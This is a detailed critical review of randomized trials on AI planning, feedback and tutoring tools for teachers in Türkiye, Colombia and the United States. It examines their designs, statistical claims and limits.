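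The researchers identified lower-performing teachers by comparing their classes' earlier results with those of other teachers in the same department. This is safer than using scores from the trial itself, as Jackson and Makarin had to do in Virginia. But a class may have low scores because the school put struggling students in it, in which case the loss may have more to do with struggling students than with weak teachers. The subgroup also contains only about half of the 193 teachers, so its estimates are less precise than the whole trial's.

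Students did not rate their motivation or confidence before the trial. Such ratings would have made the estimates more precise and let the researchers check whether chance had put more of the popular courses in the comparison group.

As in the Aila trial, teachers in the comparison group could use any other AI tool. This makes the larger effect among heavy users puzzling, because those in the comparison group presumably kept using AI. The tool should therefore have made less difference to heavy users than to beginners. Perhaps heavy users given the tool took to it so readily that their AI use increased the most, or its database may have made their lessons more uniform than an ordinary chatbot did. Still, the result does not fit a simple rule that each additional use of AI lowers motivation by a fixed amount.

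The Turkish trial also did not measure teachers' time. The outcomes publicanpolicy lists are exam performance, motivation, confidence and teachers' use of the tool. The headline of Barshay's article, that teachers save time and students may be worse off, therefore combines a benefit found in other studies with a harm found in this one. The English trials measured time but not learning, so none of the three trials can show whether the teachers who saved the most time had students who learned less.

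Sungu and colleagues describe the danger as a principal-agent problem, the economic term for when one person acts for another but has different interests. A teacher who uses AI to prepare more quickly gets a free evening, but her students are harmed if the lesson is worse. This worry is reasonable, but the results are equally consistent with teachers spending just as long on planning and making worse choices.

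### What the chat logs can explain

The researchers attribute this to teachers handing over work they should have done themselves. In the tool's logs, 66% of conversations were about producing materials such as lecture notes, homework, exams and syllabuses. Only 16% were about instructional support, such as correcting a misconception or adapting work for different students. The median conversation had two teacher prompts, and Kirschner quotes the paper as concluding that teachers typically accepted the output "with minimal iteration".

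Sungu told Barshay that relying on AI material means "losing your personal voice", and that very uniform lessons become a bit more boring. He suspects that stronger teachers treat the output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it unchanged. Kirschner agrees and argues that students expect a teacher's own examples, humor and stories.

The logs are consistent with this account but support it only weakly. They record what a teacher typed into the chatbot but not what she did afterward. A teacher who asks for ten practice problems, copies them into a document and rewrites six would appear to have accepted them all unchanged. Nobody observed the lessons or analyzed the materials teachers used. There are also no such logs for the comparison group, whose members may have been asking other chatbots for the same things.

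Asking a chatbot for materials does not necessarily make lessons worse. Teachers in the English ChatGPT trial also used it mostly for materials, and a panel found no loss of quality in a small sample of lessons. If weaker teachers in Türkiye used more of the output unchanged than stronger teachers did, their conversations should contain fewer requests for revisions. Comparing the conversations would help test this, but it would miss any edits made outside the chatbot.

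Other explanations fit the same data. Chatbots make it easy to set more tests because they can write one in seconds, and students may enjoy a course less when it has more tests and homework, even if every worksheet is good. Teachers may also have chosen material that was too hard or too easy for their classes. Counting the assignments in each course and having a panel rate them would help distinguish these explanations from the loss of a personal style.

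On average, teachers did not change their minds about whether AI helps students learn, but those who had used it heavily before the trial became more pessimistic and those who had used it little became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that people are amazed by AI at first and notice its drawbacks later. The heavy users' students also lost the most motivation, so some of these teachers may have become pessimistic because they noticed that their classes were less interested.

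Kirschner argues that the harm would be greatest for poorer children, because they tend to have less effective teachers and less help at home. He acknowledges that the trial did not measure family income. The schools were also private, so applying the result to poorer children means assuming that weaker teachers in public schools would use such a tool the same way.

### Whether it matters if students know

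The Turkish trial gives little support to the advice in Meltzer's headline to keep AI use from students. As Walker and colleagues point out, nobody had told the students that AI was used, yet their motivation fell. If they lost interest because the lessons were duller, secrecy could not have helped. Telling students might have lowered their motivation further, but testing this would require giving similar classes the same AI-assisted lessons and telling only some of them where the material came from. Another headline on Meltzer's article, "AI tools might help teachers. Students? Not so much", is closer to the review's findings.

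Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, tested the effect of a label on feedback instead of lesson plans. They recruited 150 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and excluded two who submitted no code. The other 148 had an average age of 37. The participants spent about an hour on a tutorial on making pictures with code. After each of its four modules, they submitted their code and received comments on it.

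Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, wrote all the comments from the same set of instructions. They were not identical word for word, since each responded to the participant's own code. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

- 49 people learned that the comments came from AI and received them after five seconds.
- 49 people learned that the comments came from AI and received them after a minute.
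- 50 people heard, falsely, that a human teaching assistant had written the comments, and also received them after a minute.

Human feedback normally takes longer to arrive than AI feedback, so the researchers had to delay some of the AI comments by a minute to separate the effect of the label from the effect of waiting. People who waited a minute for AI comments wrote more complex programs than those who got them almost at once, a difference of 0.55 SD that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Morris and Maes suggest that the pause gave people time to think.

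The effect of the label is less clear. Of the 50 people in the human-label group, 23 did not believe that a person had written the comments. The planned analysis left them out and compared the other 27 with the people who had waited a minute for comments labeled as AI. The 27 spent about 16 minutes on each module, compared with just over 12 for the AI group. A gap this large would arise by chance 1.3% of the time, which would normally count as significant. But the researchers had set a stricter limit of 1%, because testing five outcomes raises the risk of a false positive, so the result fell short of significance.

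Leaving out the disbelievers also undermines the random assignment, because people who trust what a researcher tells them may also be more diligent, whatever label they see. Morris and Maes found no significant differences between believers and disbelievers in age, coding experience or opinions of AI, but with groups of 27 and 23, they could have detected only large differences.

A safer comparison includes everyone who saw the human label. The published effect sizes imply that the disbelievers spent only about eight and a half minutes on each module, which brings the average for all 50 people to a little over 12 minutes, almost exactly the same as for the people who were told the truth. The human label seems to have made no difference to time spent on average, because lower effort among disbelievers offset any benefit among believers.

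The disbelievers also wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew their comments came from AI. About 26% of them said they had skimmed the comments, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups. They reported less interest in the tasks but felt as closely observed as everyone else. Morris and Maes think the apparent dishonesty put them off. That is plausible, but people who were already bored might also have been quicker to suspect a trick.

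Earlier research that Morris and Maes discuss suggests that telling students where feedback came from can change their opinion of it without changing their work. Nazaretsky and colleagues found that students gave the same feedback lower ratings after learning that AI had written it. Lipnevich and Smith found that college students improved their essays after detailed comments, whether they were told the comments came from an instructor or a computer.

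Paid adults working with an unseen teaching assistant are in a very different position from 13-year-olds who see their teacher every day. Students may be more willing to believe that a teacher they know wrote a worksheet. But they may also be better at spotting one that doesn't sound like her, and broken trust would matter more over a school year than in a one-hour tutorial. Morris and Maes recommend an honest AI label wherever students are unlikely to believe that a person did the work. Their evidence is tentative, but it is better than the evidence for hiding the use of AI.

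Teachers disagree about how much to tell students about AI-assisted feedback. In the interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, one teacher said they would always tell students, since students recognize AI text anyway. Another would tell older students but not younger ones. A third was comfortable disclosing AI's part in assessment but not in welcome notes and personal remarks, which are meant to show that the teacher cares. The one student interviewed cared more about whether the teacher had read the work, and would accept AI wording that carried the teacher's own judgment but not comments pasted in unread. The student said that discovering undisclosed AI use was a reason to seek help from someone else, but not a reason to lose motivation to learn. One student's view is weak evidence, but it suggests that a "made with AI" label might not tell students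 what they most want to know, which is whether the teacher read their work.

### The Bogotá trial

The Colombian trial tests a more structured tool, with much more training for teachers. In *Complementing Teachers*, Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2026) gave math teachers in grades 6 to 9 access to ShaIA, a planning platform from the Colombian company Mentu. In low-income areas of Bogotá, 158 public schools were eligible.

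Before asking ShaIA for a lesson, a teacher sets a learning objective and describes the class, noting, for example, that some students are migrants, have disabilities or do not speak Spanish. The platform then lists 35 factors that can affect how students learn math, in areas such as cognition, social and emotional skills, and personal background. The teacher picks the 10 to 15 that matter most for her class. For each factor, ShaIA suggests teaching strategies, such as showing an idea in several ways or predicting the methods students might try. It then builds the strategies she chooses into its lesson plans, activities and worksheets.

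The training consisted of an initial in-person session, three workshops, four school visits and three webinars. In the workshops, trainers went through complete lesson plans made with ShaIA. Teachers attended about half of the training on average, and fewer than a third reached the minimum attendance of 70%. About three-quarters used the platform at least once, and those who did used it nine times on average.

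The researchers tested students in November 2025, about three months after assigning the schools. Teachers at schools that started late had even less time with the tool. In their June 2026 paper, Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales report, as a preliminary result, that ShaIA appears to have raised math scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD. Even a 0.2 SD gain in three months would be remarkable, since it is twice the median effect Kraft found in trials of education programs.

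### Broken assignment and missing schools

The researchers sorted similar schools into 52 small groups, called blocks, and randomly chose which schools in each block would get ShaIA. This should make the schools with ShaIA closely resemble those without it. But some principals refused to take part. The paper's text reports 15 refusals, while one of its tables implies 22. To fill the empty places, the organizers gave ShaIA to seven or eight schools that the draw had put in the comparison group.

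Suppose a block contains two similar schools, A and B, and A is randomly chosen to receive ShaIA. If A's principal refuses, the researchers lose one comparison. If they then give ShaIA to B, it has the tool because its principal agreed to it. A principal who welcomes a new program may also run a better school, so higher scores at B might come from that rather than from ShaIA.

| What happened in the block | Blocks | Schools |
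|---|---|---|
| Every school kept to its assignment | 32 | 90 |
| A school refused ShaIA and no comparison school replaced it | 12 | 41 |
| A comparison school received ShaIA | 8 | 27 |

Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales leave out the last 27 schools. They also repeat the analysis with only the 90 schools in unaffected blocks, which they call the pure sample. This makes the comparison fairer, but not completely fair, because every school with ShaIA in the pure sample has a principal who accepted it, while some of the comparison schools would probably have refused if they had won the draw. The two groups are alike on nearly all the characteristics the researchers measured, but the researchers did not measure principals' enthusiasm.

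The researchers could reach only 29 of the 158 schools for the November tests, 15 with ShaIA and 14 without, because the school year was about to end. The schools they could schedule in time may have been better organized than the rest, although the 29 resemble the others on most recorded characteristics. Only eight of the 29 are in blocks where the researchers tested both a school with ShaIA and one without it, and only two of those eight are in a block where every school kept to its assignment.

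The researchers therefore had to choose between comparing all the tested schools while ignoring the original blocks, and comparing schools only within blocks, which uses very few of the schools. They prefer the first approach.

| Comparison | Schools in the sample | Difference in math scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tested schools, except those in blocks where a comparison school got ShaIA | 28 | 0.21 SD | 0.056 |
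| Pure sample only | 20 | 0.13 SD | 0.31 |
| Same 28 schools, compared within blocks | 28 | 0.52 SD | 0.12 |
| Pure sample, compared within blocks | 20 | 0.78 SD | 0.33 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if ShaIA had no effect. The p-values in the table come from a method designed for trials with few schools, and none is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The paper reports the 0.21 SD result as significant based on a simpler method, but such methods tend to overstate significance when a trial has fewer than about 30 schools. In the pure sample, where the assignment is most trustworthy, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 0.1 SD to a gain of almost 0.4 SD.

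The upper end of the headline range, 0.4 SD, has almost no support. It comes from comparing schools within blocks after subtracting the gap that existed between them in August. In the pure sample, that comparison depends almost entirely on one pair of schools, so any other difference between those two, such as a better math department, would count as an effect of ShaIA. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales call these estimates upper bounds and say the pure-sample figure is implausibly large, but they still report 0.4 SD in the abstract and use it to calculate cost-effectiveness.

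The gains were also uneven across the test. Students in schools with ShaIA scored 0.25 SD higher on probability and statistics and 0.27 SD higher on problem solving, but differed little from other students in reasoning or geometry. A tool that helps teachers discuss problems in several ways might produce this pattern. But the researchers looked at six parts of the test, and neither gain would remain significant under the kind of correction that Morris and Maes used.

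The final round of tests should be much more informative. The researchers planned to hold it before the end of November 2026, when teachers would have had the platform for about a year. They had funding to test about 6,000 students in a random sample of 69 schools. They also plan to use results from Colombia's national school-leaving exam in 2027 to 2029. Because the government collects those scores from every school, the researchers could compare all 158 schools according to the original draw, including those that refused. That would avoid the broken blocks and the selection of schools for testing. However, the effect of one program may be hard to see several years later.

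### Why the two trials might differ

The Turkish and Colombian results do not necessarily conflict. The Turkish trial found no significant change in average scores, and the most trustworthy Colombian estimate is also not significant. If the final Colombian tests confirm a gain, several differences between the trials could explain why the Turkish trial did not find one.

| | Türkiye | Bogotá |
|---|---|---|
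| Schools | Private, in one chain | Public, in low-income areas |
| Teachers | Subject departments, grades 5 to 12 | Math, grades 6 to 9 |
| Tool | Chatbot with settings for many tasks | Platform that builds plans from a description of the class |
| Training | One hour | An initial session, three workshops, four visits and three webinars |
| Time before the tests | Ten weeks | Up to three months |
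| Math or exam scores | No significant average change | 0.13 to 0.21 SD higher, not significant |
| Motivation | 0.11 SD lower | No result reported |

ShaIA prompts teachers to think about their students before it produces anything. Teachers could also use the Turkish chatbot to help with differentiation and misconceptions, but they rarely did. If a planning tool does harm by letting teachers skip that thinking, ShaIA's design might prevent some of that harm. But a teacher could still click through the list of factors without much thought, and nobody has tested ShaIA against an ordinary chatbot.

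The training may matter more than the software. It was meant to change how teachers taught as well as show them how to use the platform. Of the program's cost of $1,096 per teacher, support accounts for $832 and the license for $264. Students might have gained as much if their teachers had attended the workshops and never opened ShaIA, but the trial had no group of teachers who received only the training to test this. The Turkish trial comes closer to testing the tool by itself.

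The Colombian program costs $9.14 per student, at about 120 students per teacher. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales estimate that each gain of 0.1 SD costs $2.30 to $4.60, based on effects of 0.2 to 0.4 SD. With the pure-sample estimate of 0.13 SD, the cost would be about $7 per 0.1 SD, which is still low if the effect is real.

The Colombian and Turkish students also differed in how much room they had to improve. About 70% of Colombian students do not reach a basic level in math, so better lessons could raise scores considerably. Many of the Turkish students already scored near the top on their exams. The Colombian researchers expect the largest gains among girls and migrants, who start with lower average scores, and they designed the tool partly to help teachers with less support. In Türkiye, the students of weaker teachers did worse, so it is particularly worth checking in the final Colombian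 results whether weaker teachers benefit from the tool.

A trial with university students supports the idea that the teacher's role in designing the AI matters, although these students used the AI themselves. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to create AI tools for their own courses in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The instructors built practice tutors, coaching chatbots and role-playing exercises, most of which made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get their tools immediately or a term later.

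The researchers compared each class's exam results with those from earlier years, using exams that students took without AI. Scores rose by 0.26 SD with classes weighted equally and by 0.32 SD with students weighted equally. Both estimates are statistically significant but imprecise. The confidence interval for the class-weighted estimate runs from 0.02 to 0.51 SD. Course ratings fell by about 0.1 SD, close to the fall in motivation in Türkiye, but the fall in ratings was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

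Li and colleagues credit the gains to instructors' knowledge of their students. Their trial shows that the tools helped, but it cannot show that instructor design was the reason, because no group of classes received ready-made tools for comparison. The instructors also had technical help from the research team and kept adjusting their tools during the term. Teachers who use AI to save planning time would have little reason to do that extra work.

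## Trials of AI-drafted feedback on student work

Students read feedback themselves and can act on it the same day, so AI help with feedback might improve learning more directly than AI help with planning. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI drafts lead to more and better feedback in the same time. They base this mainly on two American trials from 2026, in university courses where teaching assistants wrote the comments.

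### How educators use the drafts

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called FeedbackWriter with 11 teaching assistants and 354 students in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. In one assignment, students could analyze a tax on agricultural water use. The instructors' marking guide listed the points a good essay should make, for example that consumers and producers share the tax burden.

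For each point in the guide, OpenAI's GPT-4o model highlights the relevant sentences, assesses whether the essay makes the point, and drafts a comment. When one student discussed only the effect on consumers, the model drafted a question about who bears the burden of the tax and a suggestion to think about both sides of the market. The comment box stays empty until the assistant fills it, so no draft reaches a student by default. Assistants can adopt, edit or discard each suggestion, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026). They can also insert a comment that instructors wrote in an earlier year.

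The assistants overruled about 11% of GPT-4o's judgments and edited about 18% of the AI-written and past comments they inserted. On first drafts, they overruled GPT-4o nearly five times per essay in the first assignment but less than once in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a clearer marking guide. They and the instructors had rewritten vague items, such as one asking for "a thorough welfare analysis", to state what the student should explain. A teacher whose guide lists only "explains ideas clearly" would probably get worse draft feedback.

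Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, tested a simpler tool in a machine learning course at Princeton, with 11 assistants and 88 students. Written comments were optional, and assistants had rarely given them. After an assistant graded an answer, the software showed either a draft comment from OpenAI's o4-mini model or a notice that there was none.

The researchers randomly chose which answers came with AI-drafted feedback. One assistant graded all the answers to each question, so differences between strict and lenient graders could not affect the comparison. The design is strong for measuring what assistants do, but it cannot show whether students learned more, because every student had some answers with drafts and some without.

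### More comments, but no time saved

At Princeton, the drafts raised the share of answers that got a comment by 10.8 percentage points, from about 22% to 32%. The increase was between 8 and 13 points in each of the four assignments, even though assistants commented less as the semester went on. They also used the drafts less over time, in 60% of their comments on the first assignment and 34% on the last. Some said checking the drafts took extra time, and one stopped reading them when deadlines were close.

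At Michigan, assistants with FeedbackWriter wrote an average of 10.5 comments on each first draft in the first assignment, while those without it wrote 6.6. In the second assignment, the averages were 15.1 and 7.5. Feedback averaged 286 words per essay with the tool and 157 without it. The comments covered only slightly more of the marking guide, 19.5% compared with 16.5%, so much of the extra text probably concerned points that assistants would have raised anyway.

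Neither tool saved time. The Michigan assistants spent about as long on each essay with AI as without it, but produced more feedback. The Princeton assistants spent 10.6 seconds longer on each answer that came with a draft, so the review's phrase "without spending more time" fits only the Michigan trial. The extra time totaled about four hours over the semester for all 11 assistants, or roughly a minute and a half per additional comment. That is a small amount of time if the comments are useful. At 10.6 seconds per answer, a teacher with 120 students would spend about 21 more minutes on each question.

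Glave and colleagues gave schoolteachers in Peru AI licenses, training and follow-up support. Use of AI rose sharply, but these teachers also saved no time on any of their core tasks, according to a summary in AI Hub for Education's *Teaching*.

### How the researchers judged quality

Lu and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, check each piece of feedback for four qualities.

| Share of feedback that | With AI suggestions | Without |
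|---|---|---|
| Gave the student something to act on | 89% | 76% |
| Guided the student without revealing the answer | 93% | 82% |
| Had a supportive tone | 97% | 81% |
| Was accurate | 98% | 96% |

Two researchers labeled 100 pieces of feedback without knowing which group they came from, and GPT-4.1's labels largely matched theirs, so the labels seem reliable. But the test favored FeedbackWriter because its instructions told GPT-4o to offer praise, be specific and ask guiding questions instead of giving answers. The higher scores show that GPT-4o followed these instructions and that assistants kept the resulting comments, but they don't measure whether such comments teach more economics. A blunt correction may sometimes be more useful than a polite question, and several assistants added hints when they thought a draft was too indirect.

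Mahinpei and colleagues had students rate the usefulness of comments on a five-point scale. The average was 3.48 when the assistant had seen an AI draft and 3.47 when not. Two instructors and a head teaching assistant also compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which group each came from. Both comments in a pair were on answers that had received the same score. The experts preferred the AI group's comment in 65 pairs and the other in 4, and had no preference in 36. Most preferences were mild, and the usual reason was that the comment was more specific.

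Only the experts noticed an improvement, which may be because they saw two comments side by side, making small differences easier to notice, while each student judged a comment alone. The comparison is also not entirely fair, since the drafts led assistants to comment on answers they would otherwise have skipped, and those may have been harder or easier to comment on. Still, there is no sign that feedback got worse as assistants gave more of it.

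### Better revisions and similar quiz scores

The Michigan students revised their essays after reading the comments. Average scores rose from 47% to 69% for students whose assistants had AI suggestions, and from 50% to 67% for the others. After adjusting for first drafts and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted feedback raised the revised essays' scores by five percentage points, or about two items in the marking guide.

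The paper reports this as an effect of 0.50 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 70th percentile. But final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so by the usual measure the effect is about 0.3 SD, enough to move that student only to about the 61st percentile. The larger figure probably comes from dividing the effect by the smaller spread that remains after the model accounts for differences between students and assistants.

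GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions. The researchers used its scores because the assistants' own grades varied too much between graders. But if GPT-4o wrongly marks an essay as missing a point and the assistant passes on its comment, the student could add a sentence that raises the score even though an economist would see no improvement. A human expert who checked 60 essays agreed with about 85% of GPT-4o's judgments, so most of the scoring is sound, but this check does not rule out errors that favor the AI group. Scoring all the essays with another company's model would be a better test.

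The trial also provides less independent evidence than if its 354 students had been assigned individually, because Lu and colleagues assigned the 11 assistants, each with a whole class section. They swapped the groups for the second assignment, so every assistant worked under both conditions. Their analysis accounts for some assistants being better than others, but not for a section doing unusually well on one assignment for an unrelated reason. The gain in revision scores is probably real, but its size is less certain than the published statistics imply.

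The day after the revised essays were due, students could take a quiz on the same economics for extra credit. After adjusting for which assignment the quiz covered and other differences, the AI group scored 0.7 points lower than the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The unadjusted averages were 59% for the AI group and 56% for the comparison group, but more of the comparison group's results came from the second assignment's quiz, on which scores were much lower.

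That analysis compares students whose revisions were equally good, so it leaves out anything they learned by revising better. That gain was probably small too, since in the same data a revision that scored five points higher went with a quiz score only about half a point higher. Students in the AI group were also less likely to take the quiz (77% compared with 85%), which would inflate their average if weaker students were the ones who skipped it.

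### Why a better revision may not mean better writing later

A student can improve an essay and get a higher score by following a comment, such as one telling her to add a paragraph about producers to her analysis of a tax. In her next essay, on a different market, she has to notice what is missing without a comment. Very specific comments might even make this harder, because she doesn't have to find the problem herself.

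Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice. Each item in the marking guide gave students about one chance to use an idea, and one correction may not be enough for them to learn it. The quiz also tested economics, not essay writing, and came too soon to measure lasting learning. In a stronger test, students would write a new essay several weeks later without comments or AI. Researchers could use the same marking guide for both essays and check whether students repeated the mistakes the comments had pointed out.

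### From university assistants to schoolteachers

Neither trial included schoolteachers, so applying the results to them is an inference. The Michigan assistants had earned top grades in the course, completed a semester of training in giving feedback, and met weekly to agree on standards. They used a detailed guide that experts had refined for the software. They also knew the subject well enough to overrule GPT-4o when it was wrong, which a teacher covering an unfamiliar subject might not be able to do.

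Schoolteachers also have other ways to give feedback. A teacher who sees her class every day can explain a common mistake to everyone in five minutes, while a university student may get no explanation except the written comment. Extra written comments may therefore help less in schools than in universities. They could help more where a teacher has so many students that most essays get only a grade.

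The closest evidence from schools is a Brazilian trial that Ferman and colleagues published in 2021, before ChatGPT. It covered about 19,000 public school students in 178 schools for a school year. Walker and colleagues report that automated feedback raised essay scores compared with no feedback, and that adding human graders did not raise scores further, although students thought the feedback was better. This suggests that a human check may not always improve results. But the software did not generate free-form comments as a chatbot does, so it was less likely to give invented or misleading advice.

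### AI feedback compared with educators' own

Other trials compare AI feedback that goes straight to students with feedback from educators. Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied 391 German students in grades 10 and 11 who wrote essays in English. Some received comments from teachers, and others from GPT-4, either immediately or after the same delay as the teachers' comments. Walker and colleagues report no significant difference in the quality of the revisions or in later writing. Students found immediate AI feedback more useful and motivating, but they did not spend longer revising or change more of the text.

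That trial measured students' later writing, which the Michigan trial did not. But it had no group that got no feedback, so it cannot show whether either kind of feedback improved that writing. An earlier German experiment included such a group. *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) found that AI comments improved students' revisions by 0.19 SD compared with no comments. This shows that AI feedback can help students revise, but not that it improves their later writing.

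*LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 197 American college students recruited online. In a session of about an hour, participants answered 13 practice questions about how to combine words and pictures in teaching materials. One group received feedback from GPT-5 that responded to their answers, along with a relevant lecture slide and optional audio. The other group received comments that educators had written in advance.

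Both groups improved, and their final test scores did not differ significantly. Participants rated the AI feedback as clearer, more specific and more motivating, and said it took less mental effort. But the educators' comments were fixed, so everyone who gave the same multiple-choice answer saw the same explanation. The trial therefore compares GPT-5 with something like the answer section of a textbook, and shows little about how AI compares with a teacher who reads each student's work.

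Zhao and colleagues also estimate that their system is almost three times as efficient as writing feedback by hand, based on the number of words in the AI's instructions (356) and in the educators' comments (985). This is weak evidence of time saved, because nobody timed the educators and a reusable set of instructions takes testing as well as typing.

### No significant difference is not the same as equivalence

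Zhao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in learning between their two groups. They call the learning "equivalent", and the Stanford review's table lists it as "statistically equivalent", but a nonsignificant difference does not establish equivalence.

An equivalence test works like the non-inferiority test described earlier, but the data must rule out an important difference in either direction. If researchers set the limit at 0.1 SD, for example, the whole confidence interval must lie between 0.1 SD worse and 0.1 SD better.

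The published statistics imply that participants with AI feedback scored about 0.14 SD higher than those with fixed comments, after adjusting for the first test, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 SD lower to 0.42 SD higher. AI feedback could therefore have been slightly worse than the fixed comments or considerably better. The trial makes a large disadvantage unlikely, but it doesn't show that the two are equivalent.

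The German trial had about 130 students in each group, if the groups were equal in size. Without adjusting for earlier scores, a comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of about ±0.24 SD. That is larger than the benefit of AI feedback over no feedback in the 2024 experiment, so the trial could easily have missed a difference that matters. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 430 students in each group for a good chance of showing equivalence within 0.2 SD, and about 1,700 for 0.1 SD.

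The Princeton students' ratings are better evidence of similarity. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.13 points lower to 0.12 points higher on a five-point scale, so any average difference in how useful students found the rated comments was small. But students chose which comments to rate, and the ratings don't measure how much they learned.

Smaller trials of AI and teacher feedback are even less precise. *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* reported an experiment with 70 graduate students in three groups, in which students made fewer revisions after AI feedback than after a teacher's. *Teacher peer or AI* (Weidlich et al., 2025) compared feedback from teachers, classmates and AI in a field experiment with 90 participants. With about 23 to 30 people per group, neither trial could reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations.

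Average results may also hide differences between students. In an experiment with 801 students, *AI feedback effects on argumentative writing* compared AI comments with prompts that asked students to assess their own drafts. AI comments helped weaker writers most, while stronger writers gained more from assessing themselves. Strong writers can often find the problems in their own drafts, and looking for them is useful practice. If this pattern holds in ordinary classes, teachers might do better to give AI comments only to some students.

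### Praise and criticism by race

Barshay has also covered research in which AI gave Black students more praise and less criticism. A student who gets gentler comments than a classmate on an equally good essay may miss a chance to improve it, because criticism shows students what to fix. In the Michigan trial, students revised better when assistants adopted more of the AI's critical comments, while its praise made no detectable difference. This is only a correlation, because assistants chose which comments to use.

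A model can treat students differently by race only if something in the request indicates their race, such as a name, a description of the student, or the essay itself. The Princeton tool sent the model the question, the instructor's solution, the marking guide and the student's answer, but no separate description of the student. That should reduce the risk, but it may not remove it for personal essays, in which students often write about their families and communities.

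Studies of AI scoring suggest that leaving out such descriptions may not be enough. According to summaries from AI Hub for Education, Rooein, Benedetto and Hovy found that hints about a student in an earlier conversation raised one model's essay scores by 1.57 points, while stating the student's background directly changed them only slightly. In another study listed there, Feser and Tschisgale tested 11 ways of scoring physics explanations with AI. All 11 were more likely to underestimate the understanding of students who wrote poorly, with odds 1.3 to 3.9 times as high. Both studies examined scores rather than comments, but a model that misses a correct idea in a clumsy sentence could also tell a student to add something she has already said.

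A teacher who approves comments one at a time could easily miss a racial pattern, because each comment may look reasonable on its own. A school or software company can test for one by submitting the same essay many times, changing only the student's name or description, and comparing how much praise and criticism each version receives.

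## Trials of AI advice to tutors and teachers

Some AI tools advise tutors and teachers, who still do the teaching. These tools might suggest how a tutor could respond to a mistake, identify students who are falling behind, or show a teacher how often she asked students to explain their thinking. Students benefit only if the educator uses the advice well.

### Suggestions during a tutoring session

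In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) reported the first randomized trial of AI support for live tutoring. They worked with FEV Tutor, a company whose tutors taught math by online chat. The students were in grades 3 to 6 at nine schools in a large district in the southern United States, and all had scored below grade level the previous spring.

Tutor CoPilot adds a button that tutors can click when they are unsure how to reply to a student, such as one who writes that 1/4 is bigger than 1/3 because 4 is bigger than 3. The software replaces any names with placeholders and sends the lesson topic and up to ten recent messages to OpenAI's GPT-4 model. GPT-4 drafts three replies based on different teaching strategies, such as a hint, a worked example or a simpler question. The tutor can send one as it is, edit it, ask for a new version or pick another strategy, and the student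 sees only what the tutor sends.

GPT-4's instructions come from earlier research in which experienced teachers thought aloud about how to respond to students' mistakes. The researchers turned that reasoning into steps for GPT-4 to follow. American teachers then rated its replies higher than those FEV's tutors had originally sent. The tutors had set a low standard, often sending scripted messages such as "Please try again" or simply giving the answer.

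The trial ran for about seven weeks in the spring of 2024. FEV randomly assigned 450 tutors to get the tool and training in using it, and 450 to work as usual. The Stanford review's table lists 900 tutors and 1,800 students, but the current version of the paper analyzes 783 tutors and 1,013 students, because some tutors left or never taught a student from the district during the trial.

Students whose tutors had the tool mastered the lesson topic in 66% of sessions, compared with 62% for other students. With tutors in the bottom third of the company's quality ratings, the figures were 65% and 56%. With the least experienced third of tutors, the figures were 68% and 61%.

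Tutors used the tool in 599 of their 2,014 sessions, or about 30%. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the chance of mastery by 14 percentage points, which is roughly the four-point average gain divided by the share of sessions in which tutors used it. This estimate assumes that the tool made no difference in the other 70%. If tutors had learned better ways to respond from earlier suggestions and applied them in sessions where they didn't use the tool, 14 points would be too high.

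The four-point gain is fairly well supported. The main analysis accounts for repeat meetings between the same student and tutor, but not for some tutors being consistently better than others. When the researchers also accounted for differences between tutors, the gain was 3.7 points (95% confidence interval about 0.6 to 6.8) and still statistically significant.

### What mastery measured

Mastering a topic meant passing an exit ticket, a short test on the lesson's material at the end of the session. Students took it without the tutor's help and had to pass it to move on to the next lesson.

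Students who did not attempt the ticket counted as not passing. Attempts rose from about 84% to 86% of sessions, and the pass rate among those who attempted it rose from 73% to 76%. By a simple calculation, about a third of the overall gain came from more students attempting the ticket and the rest from the higher pass rate among those who did. The increase in attempts could be due to chance, but if it is real, part of the benefit may be that more students finished their practice in time to attempt the ticket.

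Wang and colleagues used exit tickets as their main outcome. Students take these tests minutes after a lesson, so the results do not show whether they will remember the topic at the end of the year. The researchers had planned to use the end-of-year math test, but students changed tutors so often that few had much more exposure to the tool than others. On average, a student had about four sessions during the trial, two of them with a tutor who had the tool, and the tutor used it in fewer than one of those two.

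The trial found no significant effect on end-of-year test scores, but students had so little exposure to the tool that this is almost no evidence about the effect of a full year of use. The confidence interval runs from about 0.10 SD worse to 0.09 SD better for students whose tutors had the tool at every session, compared with students whose tutors never had it.

The researchers also estimated that a student with 30 sessions in a year would pass about 1.2 more exit tickets. In the previous year, students' test scores were about 0.02 SD higher for each additional ticket they passed, so the gain would be about 0.024 SD. That is below Kraft's threshold for a small effect, and it may be too high, since students who pass more tickets may also work harder in class. A trial would need about 16,000 students to confirm it. However, the tool costs about $20 per tutor per year, compared with at least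 $4,800 per teacher for a typical coaching program, so even a very small gain could be worth the money.

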